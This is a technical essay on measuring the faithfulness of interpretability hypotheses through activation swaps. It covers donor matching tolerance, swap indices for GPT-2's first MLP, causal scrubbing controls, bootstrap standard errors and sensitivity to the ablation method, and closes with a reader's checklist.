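Keeping the relation fixed removes most of the first MLP's effect, while keeping the subject fixed removes most of layer-9 attention's effect. If the contributions of subject and relation are additive, the relation accounts for 62% of the first MLP's effect, the subject for 20% and everything else for 18% (own calculation).

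This is the study's best evidence about content, but "relation" may be too abstract a description. The swap happens at the last position of the prompt, and prompts about the same relation may often end in the same word. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of an attention head in GPT-2 small, reports that the first MLP's output often matters more to later parts of the model than the original word embedding does for identifying the word at a position. Removing the original embedding after the first MLP slightly reduced the model's average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044. The first MLP may therefore be carrying the final word of the prompt. Guo and colleagues could test this with donors that have a different relation but the same final word.

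Same-subject pairs also had looser matches, with a typical gap in margin between donor and recipient 1.63 times as large as for same-relation pairs. This is unsurprising, since 150 prompts about 47 subjects leave each prompt only about two possible donors with the same subject (own calculation). For the first MLP, looser matches would tend to raise the 0.172 and so exaggerate the contrast with 0.081, although the researchers say they make this finding conservative. Their argument does work for layer-9 attention, where same-subject pairs had the smaller effect despite the looser matches.

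### Varying the number of neighbours

The researchers repeated the factual recall experiment on GPT-2 small, varying the number of eligible neighbours, k, from only the closest match to the whole dataset of 500 prompts.

| k | First MLP | Layer-9 attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.124 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.178 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 0.049 |
| 25 | 0.137 | 0.052 |
| 50 | 0.189 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.154 | 0.057 |
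| Random donor | 0.167 | 0.048 |

The first MLP's index is at least 2.5 times that of layer-9 attention in every row, so the order of these two components doesn't depend on k. The index also shows no clear trend as k changes. The researchers had drawn the original set of donors with k = 10 too, and when they reran it, it gave 0.170, compared with 0.152 for the new set. Redrawing donors under the same rule therefore moves the index by about as much as most changes in k.

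The tolerance curve is nearly flat. Ten-neighbour matching recovers 85% and random donors recover 83% (own calculation), so matching on margin and attribution size barely preserves the information that the first MLP carries. Matching on the relation has a much larger effect, reducing the index from 0.214 to 0.081. The stability is reassuring for the ranking, but it also means that the matching rule had very little effect on this task.

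### Balance, reweighting and separate relations

Because the rule ignores the relation, the researchers checked whether donors and recipients had the same mix of relations. They used Cramér's V, which is 0 when two groups have the same mix, and treated values below 0.1 as balanced. They made similar checks on answer type and prompt length, using the standardised mean difference for prompt length.

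| Feature | Matched donors | Random donors |
|---|---|---|
| Relation (Cramér's V) | 0.229 | 0.173 |
| Type of answer (Cramér's V) | 0.091 | 0.040 |
| Prompt length (standardised mean difference) | 0.041 | −0.033 |

The relation fails the test, but random pairing would fail it too. With 500 donors and 500 recipients, the reported p-value of 0.018 implies about 34 relations, and with that many categories chance alone gives a V of about 0.18 (own calculations). The limit of 0.1 is therefore too strict here, and the matched donors are only somewhat less balanced than they would be under random pairing.

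Cramér's V also compares the groups as wholes, so it can't show how often a donor has the same relation as its own recipient. The researchers' reweighting addresses this. They weighted each pair by the frequency its combination of relations would have if donor and recipient were independent, divided by the observed frequency, so pairs with over-represented combinations count for less.

After reweighting, the first MLP still ranked first, and its index rose from 0.181 to 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.137 to 0.242. We would expect a rise if matching had paired too many prompts with the same relation, but this one is well within sampling error. The weights reduced the effective sample size from 500 to 376, which is acceptable. However, 34 relations have 1,156 possible combinations, so 500 pairs cover fewer than half of them, and reweighting can't add the missing ones.

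The researchers also computed the index separately for the 22 relations with at least ten recipients. The first MLP's index was 0.93 for "owned by" (Wikidata code P127), 0.57 for "occupation" (P106) and 0.35 for "genre" (P136), but it was above 0.10 for only half of the relations. The overall figure of 0.181 combines a few relations where the swap has a large effect with many where it has little. The Yahoo example comes from "owned by", the most sensitive relation. For layer-9 attention, the highest index for any relation was 0.13.

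### The error bound and the warning flag

A standard Sobol index assumes that the inputs are independent, which the components of a network are not. Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the swap index can be from an ideal index with independent components:

**|swap index − ideal index| ≤ (16 × B × ε_int + 3 × ε_dep) ÷ v₀**

B is the largest possible size of the output, and v₀ is a lower limit on the output's variance in the ideal setting. The *interchange error* ε_int measures how far a real swap is from a perfect resampling of the component. The *dependence error* ε_dep measures the effect of treating the components as independent. Better matching can reduce ε_int but doesn't remove ε_dep.

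In simulations where the researchers could calculate both errors, the bound always held, and the error in the index was usually well below it. The bound is hard to use on a real network because nobody can observe the errors directly, and it can be very loose. If margins could be as large as 10 and had a variance of 4, an interchange error of 0.01 would allow the index to be wrong by 0.4 (own calculation), more than twice the first MLP's index.

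An ideal Sobol index is always between 0 and 1, so as a simpler check, the researchers flag any component whose swap or zero index is above 1 and don't interpret it. In GPT-2 small, they flagged 3 of 72 combinations of component and task, all in the first layer and none on factual recall. One was the first MLP on the repeated-sequence task. Swapping it in one example moved the correct word from first place to 3,408th and filled the top five with words from the donor's prompt.

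To show why the flag should work, the researchers simulated a small network whose later part depends on the usual relationship between its components. The index was about 0.01 with close donors and rose above 1 with random donors. In the factual recall experiment, random donors did not raise the index in this way.

The flag can easily miss problems because it measures only the average size of the effect. When the researchers replaced the first MLP's output with random noise, the index was 0.101, lower than with real donors. Donors from a different task gave 0.196. For layer-9 attention, the figures were 0.033 and 0.083. None of these is close to 1, even though random noise is not a natural activation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the flag and their other checks catch only some gross violations. An intervention can also have a modest effect through a pathway that the network doesn't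 normally use, and Liu and Chen showed that such a pathway can produce the expected answer. Grant and colleagues raise the possibility that an intervention changes behaviour that the margin doesn't measure.

An index above 1 can also be a false alarm. Suppose the margin is a − b, where components a and b each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The variance of the margin is 0.2, and swapping a with a random donor gives an index of 5 (own calculation). The network is linear and has no hidden pathway, but the swap breaks the normal cancellation between a and b. Sampling error can also push an index slightly above 1. In one set of simulations that satisfied the researchers' assumptions almost perfectly, two of the six swap indices were 1.035 and 1.012.

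### Close activations or balanced prompts

Guo and colleagues describe a trade-off in matching. Matching more closely on activations makes swaps more realistic and reduces the interchange error, while matching more closely on properties of the prompts, such as the relation, improves balance. Adding prompt properties to the distance measure requires donors to be close on more features at once, so their activations may be less similar. The relative weight of each feature controls the trade-off.

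Research on activation patching, the general term for such swaps, gives another reason to prefer similar donors. An experimenter can put the donor's activation into the recipient's run, or the recipient's activation into the donor's run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two measured effects differ by an *interaction*, which reflects how the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. The interaction disappears if the readout is linear. Otherwise, its maximum size grows with the distance between the two activations and with the difference in the rest of the network. When paired prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the two kinds of swap gave rankings of attention heads with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts on the task about who receives something, the correlation was 0.509.

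The trade-off seems less important for factual recall, where random donors gave about the same index as close ones. A bigger risk is trying to improve balance by including the relation in the distance measure, as the researchers suggest. This would produce more pairs with the same relation and so remove much of the content that the first MLP carries. They also suggest *entropy balancing*, which weights the pairs so that the groups have the same averages. This suits a swap experiment better because it can balance the mix of relations without requiring each donor to share its recipient's relation.

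### Matching on the model's own output

A statistician might object that Guo and colleagues match on the outcome, since the margin is both the outcome in this experiment and one of the criteria for choosing donors. Stuart advises against this because a researcher could choose the matched sample that gives a desired result. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, likewise argues that researchers should design observational studies without looking at the final outcomes.

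The objection is weaker than it appears because the matching uses the margin from the normal run, before the swap can affect it. That margin is more like a pupil's earlier test score than the final exam mark. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (2020) argues that hiding the outcomes is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding bias, and discusses fixing the whole analysis in advance as an alternative.

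But a variable isn't safe to match on just because it was measured before the intervention. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, warns that controlling for some pre-treatment variables can introduce bias. Matching on the margin is a problem here because the component helps produce it, so donors with similar margins tend to have similar content in that component.

Suppose the margin is the sum of two independent, normally distributed contributions, and the swapped component provides a share S of the variance. The swap index is then S with random donors and S × (1 − S) with donors that match exactly on the margin (own derivation).

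| Share of variance | Index with random donors | Index with exact matches on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Exact matching on the margin would give an index of zero to a component that carries everything, and would make components with shares of 20% and 80% look equally important. The effect in the real experiment should be much smaller, because the margin is only one of 13 features and the main indices are low. The donor sweep supports this, since unmatched random donors gave nearly the same results. But the sweep covered only two components on one task, so it can't rule out distortions elsewhere in the ranking.

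Guo and colleagues reply that their rule defines the intervention and isn't meant to balance every property of the prompts. This is a fair answer to the charge of bias, because each donor rule has its own correct index. But it doesn't fully justify comparing components, because the same rule restricts the content of some components more than others. The random donors are a better test of whether the researchers matched on a bad variable than the reweighted ranking, which they present as the relevant test. Reweighting corrects the mix of relations but leaves the matching on the margin in place.

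### How the experiment differs from causal scrubbing

In Redwood Research's causal scrubbing, donors agree with recipients on the hypothesis feature, so a large effect counts against the hypothesis. Guo and colleagues match on the margin and the size of each layer's contribution to keep the swaps realistic, without claiming that any component represents these features. In their experiment, a large effect identifies an important component. They also swap one component at a time instead of many together.

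The comparison of subjects and relations comes closest to a scrubbing test. Testing the hypothesis that the first MLP represents the relation requires donors with the same relation, and these recover 92% of the loss. Donors with a different subject and a different relation already recover 79% (own calculations), so matching on the relation adds 13 points. The 8 points that same-relation donors don't recover are hypothesis error, because the relation matches exactly.

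That error could be too low, because the researchers also matched donors to recipients closely on the margin within each kind of pair, which may make them agree on other content. A proper scrubbing test would draw donors at random from all prompts with the recipient's relation, including those that end in a different word.

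## Reporting a faithfulness score across tolerances

A score at a single tolerance doesn't show how much the matching rule matters. Guo and colleagues had to vary the number of neighbours to show this. Reporting the whole tolerance curve takes little extra computing, because every swap within 1 km is also within 3 km, so the experimenter can reuse the same runs for several tolerances.

### The order of work

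1. Before computing any scores, fix the hypothesis feature, the distance measure, the loss, the range of tolerances and the tolerance error that would be acceptable. If these choices depend on the network's losses, make them on separate inputs.
2. Count the eligible donors at each tolerance.
3. Run the swaps at four or more tolerances, each about half the previous one, with the same recipients throughout and no self-matches.
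4. Run three controls: a ceiling, a floor and a placebo.
5. Plot the tolerance curve, with the donor counts beneath it on the same horizontal axis.
6. Estimate the score at zero tolerance from the tolerances with plenty of donors, and report it separately from the slope.
7. Report standard errors and the changes in loss on individual inputs.

The *ceiling* is the score when the experiment makes every swap except the one at the component in question. It is 100% when the experiment swaps only one component, and usually lower in a full causal scrub. The *floor* is the score with random donors. It can be high. In the parenthesis classifier, random donors at one head still gave 84%.

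The *placebo* is a feature that the component shouldn't represent. Its tolerance gives each recipient about as many donors as the real feature's tolerance does. If the placebo scores nearly as well as the real feature, the hypothesis accounts for little of the score. A random number attached to each input would work as a placebo, but a real property of the inputs, such as text length, is a harder test because it may correlate with things the network uses.

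### A worked example

Suppose a network predicts fares for 4,000 taxi trips. Distances are normally distributed with a mean of 24 km and a standard deviation of 6 km. A trip costs 1 per kilometre, plus 4 at night, plus tolls with a variance of 10. Half of the trips are at night, and the three parts of the fare are independent. One component carries the distance and night charges, and another carries the tolls.

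The hypothesis is that the first component represents distance. The experiment is a full causal scrub, so it also swaps the tolls component between trips with similar tolls, which adds 4 to the loss. The original loss is 5 and the shuffled loss is 105, so each unit of added loss lowers the score by one point. The table gives expected values, without sampling error (own calculations).

| Donors for the first component | Median number of donors | Trips with no donor | Loss | Loss recovered |
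|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap (ceiling) | – | – | 9.0 | 96.0% |
| Distance within 5 m | 2 | 21% | – | – |
| Distance within 0.75 km | 318 | 0% | 17.2 | 87.8% |
| Distance within 1.5 km | 632 | 0% | 17.8 | 87.2% |
| Distance within 3 km | 1,243 | 0% | 20.0 | 85.0% |
| Distance within 6 km | 2,323 | 0% | 28.7 | 76.3% |
| Same fare zone | 1,364 | 0% | 22.5 | 82.5% |
| Similar description length (placebo) | 1,243 | 0% | 71.8 | 33.2% |
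| Any other trip (floor) | 3,999 | 0% | 89.0 | 16.0% |

The experimenter shouldn't report a score at a tolerance of 5 m, because a fifth of the trips have no donor. If the program allowed self-matches, they would make up 48% of the draws and the score would be about 92%. A placebo with equally small donor sets would reveal the problem, because its score would rise from 33% to 64%.

Applying the formula for a linear readout to the scores at 1.5 and 3 km gives a limit of 88% at zero tolerance, and the score at 0.75 km fits the same curve. Of the 15-point shortfall at 3 km, 4 points come from the tolls component, 8 from hypothesis error and 3 from the tolerance. The slope affects only the last 3 points, so an experimenter who reported only the 85% score at 3 km would be combining three different problems.

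Exact matching on distance would recover 72 of the 80 points between the floor and the ceiling. The placebo, description length, beats the floor because it has a correlation of 0.5 with distance, but it still scores far below distance. The component therefore mostly represents distance but also carries other information that the network uses. The next step is to add the time of day to the hypothesis and see whether that recovers the remaining 8 points.

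#### Two hypotheses that change places

Another researcher proposes that the component represents only the trip's fare zone, where each zone covers 6 km of distance. Two trips are either in the same zone or not, so this hypothesis has one score, 82.5%. That is higher than the distance hypothesis's score at a tolerance of 6 km (76.3%) but lower than its score at 3 km (85.0%). The curves cross at about 4 km.

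The zone hypothesis scores higher than the distance hypothesis at 6 km only because its donors are closer matches in distance. Trips in the same zone have an average squared gap in distance of about 5.5, compared with 11.7 for trips whose distances differ by at most 6 km. The network uses differences in distance within a zone, which is why distance has the higher limit. Comparing the hypotheses at similar donor counts would also give the right order here, since the median is 1,243 donors at 3 km and 1,364 for zones. If two curves cross within the range the data support, the experimenter should report the crossing point and base the ranking on the limits.

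### Controls in a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides a good example of controls. The network moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and in new mazes the network sometimes heads for that corner instead.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers picked out 11 that seemed to track the cheese. If these channels represent only the location of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from another maze should change nothing as long as the cheese is in the same place.

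The researchers tested this in 30 mazes. They compared donors that had the cheese in the same place with donors from random mazes, and repeated both tests on 11 other channels chosen at random. The table shows the change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves, averaged over every open square.

| | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
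| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The bottom row helps rule out one explanation for the top row's fall from 1.26% to 0.88%, which is that mazes with the cheese in the same place are more alike in general, making any swap between them milder. For random channels, the change was slightly larger when the cheese was matched.

The table is also evidence against the strict form of the hypothesis. With the cheese matched exactly, swapping the cheese-tracking channels still had a larger effect than swapping random ones. Mini and colleagues acknowledge the results are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest they may have picked channels with a large overall influence on the network's moves. Random channels with a similar influence would have been a better control.

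The result looks much stronger with a different outcome. At the square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate, swaps changed the network's preferred move in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Matching the cheese removed about 73% of the effect at these squares, compared with 30% in the average over all squares (own calculations). Because the result depends so much on the outcome, choosing the outcome in advance matters as much as choosing the tolerance.

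The experiment lacks a placebo feature, such as donors with a similar arrangement of walls but the cheese elsewhere, and it uses only one tolerance, an exact match. A separate test hints at what a curve might look like. The researchers computed the difference that the cheese makes to the activations in one maze, then subtracted it in another maze to make the network ignore the cheese. Judging by eye, they found that this worked only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position on a 25 × 25 grid. A tolerance of three or four tiles might therefore be too wide.

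### When gains and losses cancel

An average loss can hide large changes on individual inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* has two small examples, both using mean absolute error as the loss.

In one example, the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the correct answer is 1 if the two bits differ (the XOR function). The network always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time and its loss is 0.5. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Swapping inputs that share a second bit makes the output random, but the loss is still 0.5, as it is when the labels are shuffled. The post describes this as 100% of the loss recovered, but the formula gives zero divided by zero, and a score has no meaning when the network does no better than shuffled labels.

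In the other example, the network has some skill. Each input is a list of digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sum of the whole list. The network adds everything correctly but then adds 2, so its loss is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Half of the swaps leave the last number unchanged, and the error stays at 2. A quarter replace 1 with −1, which cancels the network's mistake and reduces the error to 0. The remaining quarter replace −1 with 1, which increases the error to 4. The average error is still 2, and with a shuffled loss of 6, the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

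The losses on individual inputs make the mistake easy to find. For lists that end in −1, the average loss rises from 2 to 3, and for lists that end in 1, it falls from 2 to 1 (own calculation). This also indicates which number the hypothesis wrongly ignores. Two summaries capture the problem:

- **net change** = average of (scrubbed loss − original loss)
- **gross change** = average of |scrubbed loss − original loss|

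In the example with the lists, the net change is 0 and the gross change is 1, which is a quarter of the difference between the shuffled and original losses. In the XOR example, the net change is 0 and the gross change is 0.5 (own calculations). The experimenter should compute the gross change for each swap before averaging over donors, because the effects of a recipient's good and bad donors can also cancel out.

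#### Average, divergence or worst case

Researchers disagree about whether the average loss should be the main measure. Redwood Research prefers the average loss because some of a network's behaviour is noise. If an explanation had to reproduce every output, it would have to account for that noise too, and even a network with random weights would need a detailed explanation.

A reader of Redwood's appendix replied with a counterexample. A network has learned sin(x), but the experimenter measures its loss on data where the correct answer is always 0. A scrubbed network that computed cos(x) would have about the same average loss, although its answers are very different. Comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the original ones would reveal the difference. The response was that the experimenter can choose a loss that measures closeness to sin(x), and that comparing outputs can also miss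 flaws in an explanation. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation with only the first term reproduces every output but leaves out the other two terms of the mechanism.

The discussion under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* adds a practical reason to measure divergence, meaning how far the scrubbed network's outputs are from the original's. A mechanism that doesn't affect the average loss on one dataset might be very important on another, so anyone predicting how the network will behave on other data needs to know about it.

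Another proposal is to score a hypothesis by the worst swaps it permits. In the list example, choosing the worst donor for each recipient raises the loss from 2 to 3 and lowers the score from 100% to 75% (own calculation). The people who wrote the examples agree that this would avoid the cancellation, but expect a maximum to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

Worst-case scoring also makes the tolerance matter much more. With a linear readout, the worst donor is at the edge of the caliper, so its squared gap is c² instead of the average of c²/3, and the tolerance error triples. With a threshold at the mean, every recipient within c of the threshold gets a donor from the other side, so a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations lowers the score by about 32 points instead of 8, even if the hypothesis is right (own derivations). Worst-case scores are most useful with exact classes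 or very narrow calipers.

The average loss is a reasonable main score to report for a claim about why a network performs well. For a claim about how the network computes its answers, the experimenter should also report the gross change or a divergence. These measures require no extra runs, but they are rarely zero even for a good hypothesis, so the experimenter should compare each one with its values for the placebo and for random donors.

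### Standard errors and reused donors

A faithfulness score varies partly because the experimenter draws donors at random and partly because a different dataset would contain different recipients and donors. More runs on the same dataset reduce only the first source of variation.

The usual tool for the second problem is the *bootstrap*. The researcher repeatedly draws a dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, reruns the whole analysis on each one, and uses the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. Abadie and Imbens (2006) prove in *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators* that the bootstrap doesn't work in general for nearest-neighbour matching with a fixed number of matches.

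In one example, each treated unit is matched to the nearest control on one evenly spread covariate, and the same control can serve several treated units. With equal numbers of treated units and controls, the bootstrap overestimates the variance by 19% in large samples. The overestimate approaches 74% when there are many more controls than treated units. When treated units greatly outnumber controls, the bootstrap underestimates the variance by up to 17%. In simulations with 100 units in each group, intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so about 97% of the time, a modest error that doesn't disappear with more data.

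The problem may be worse in a swap experiment, because a bootstrap sample contains duplicates. About 63% of its entries have at least one identical copy in the sample (own calculation). With nearest-neighbour matching, such a copy would be the recipient's closest donor, so most swaps would change nothing and the bootstrap scores would be far too high. Excluding self-matches doesn't help unless the program also excludes the copies.

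Lin and Han (2024), in *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators*, prove that the ordinary bootstrap works if the number of matches grows with the sample at a suitable rate, with a correction for bias when there are several covariates. This is encouraging for calipers that give each recipient hundreds of donors, because a few copies then matter little. They also list alternatives for a small number of matches, including methods that resample whole matched sets. *Bootstrap inference of matching estimators for average treatment effects* (2015) proposes another, the wild bootstrap, which resamples the regression residuals along with the estimated effects.

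#### Resampling fixed pairs

A simpler approach is to match once, keep each recipient with its donor, and resample the pairs. This avoids the duplicates but treats the pairs as independent, which they aren't if several share a donor. Abadie and Imbens give a variance formula in which a control's contribution grows with the square of the number of times it is used. In their example with equal groups, reusing controls makes the variance 2.5 times what it would be if each were used once. All the random variation in that example comes from the controls, so resampling fixed pairs would give a standard error about 37% too small (own calculation).

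Resampling fixed pairs is defensible in three situations:

- Each donor supplies only a small share of the activations, as in matching without replacement.
- The experimenter averages each recipient's loss over many donors, so that no single donor has much influence.
- The score is meant to apply to new recipients with the same pool of donors, so variation in the pool doesn't matter.

If a few donors supply many recipients, the experimenter can resample whole bins instead, because inputs in different bins never share donors. With calipers, the donor pools overlap, so there are no separate blocks to resample. Abadie and Imbens recommend their own variance formula or *subsampling*, which repeats the analysis on smaller samples drawn without replacement. Subsampling doesn't duplicate inputs, but it leaves fewer donors, so the tolerance must be loose enough to keep them plentiful.

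An experimenter comparing two hypotheses should test both on the same recipients and calculate the standard error of the difference between their scores. Recipients that are hard for the network tend to affect both scores, so the difference is usually more precise than either score.

### Sensitivity to the ablation method

Tolerance is one of many choices that affect a faithfulness score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much the others could matter. It re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that identifies which person in a sentence receives something. The original researchers had replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

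Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method and obtained faithfulness scores from below 0% to above 100%. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating the connections between components gave higher scores than ablating whole components. Ablating every position in the text gave lower scores than ablating only the positions the circuit excludes. Using more examples to calculate the average activations raised the score.

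The score also depended on the order of averaging and division. The original researchers averaged the preferences over all prompts, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores, with some prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. This happens when the full model's preference is close to zero. Suppose two prompts have preferences of 4 and 0.1 in the full model, and 3 and 1 in the circuit. The percentage calculated from the averages is 98%, but the average of the percentages is 538% (own calculation). For this reason, an experimenter should report changes in loss for individual inputs, not percentages.

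The ablation method can also determine which circuit is correct. One test case is a tiny hand-built network that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero breaks the network, but resampling it has no effect because every donor has the same positions. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task. The same question arises with a narrow donor pool, for any feature that all the donors share with the input.

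*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, standardised several of these choices. It fixes the donor inputs for each input, so everyone makes the same swaps. It also scores circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. One of its two main measures for circuits is the area between the curve of faithfulness scores across these sizes and a perfect score, so 0 is best. Scores above and below 100% both count as errors, so they can't cancel across sizes, although changes on individual prompts still can. Random circuits, used as a control, got between 0.68 and 0.75, while the best methods got below 0.1 on most tasks.

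Fixing the donors makes results comparable but doesn't show that they are the right donors. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the donor inputs and the metric still largely define the task. Methods also did better when they searched for circuits using the same kind of ablation that the benchmark uses for scoring. On the circuit task in GPT-2, one method scored 0.03 with the benchmark's donors and 0.29 with averages (lower is better).

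This part of the benchmark does not vary match tolerance. Its use of a whole curve is a good model for reporting tolerance, but reducing a tolerance curve to its area would be a mistake. The area would combine the limit, which depends on the hypothesis, with the slope, which depends largely on the readout, and it would change with the range of tolerances.

### A checklist for reading someone else's score

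1. What did donors have to share with recipients, and how close did they have to be?
2. Did the experimenter choose the tolerance and the loss before seeing the scores?
3. How many donors did a typical recipient have, how many recipients had none, and were self-matches or exact copies possible?
4. What were the scores with random donors, with a placebo feature and with no swap at that component?
5. Does the score level off as the tolerance narrows, and at what value?
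6. Do competing hypotheses keep the same order at every well-supported tolerance?
7. How large are the changes on individual inputs, including improvements?
8. Does the standard error allow for donors that supplied many recipients?
9. Would another reasonable ablation method give a similar score?
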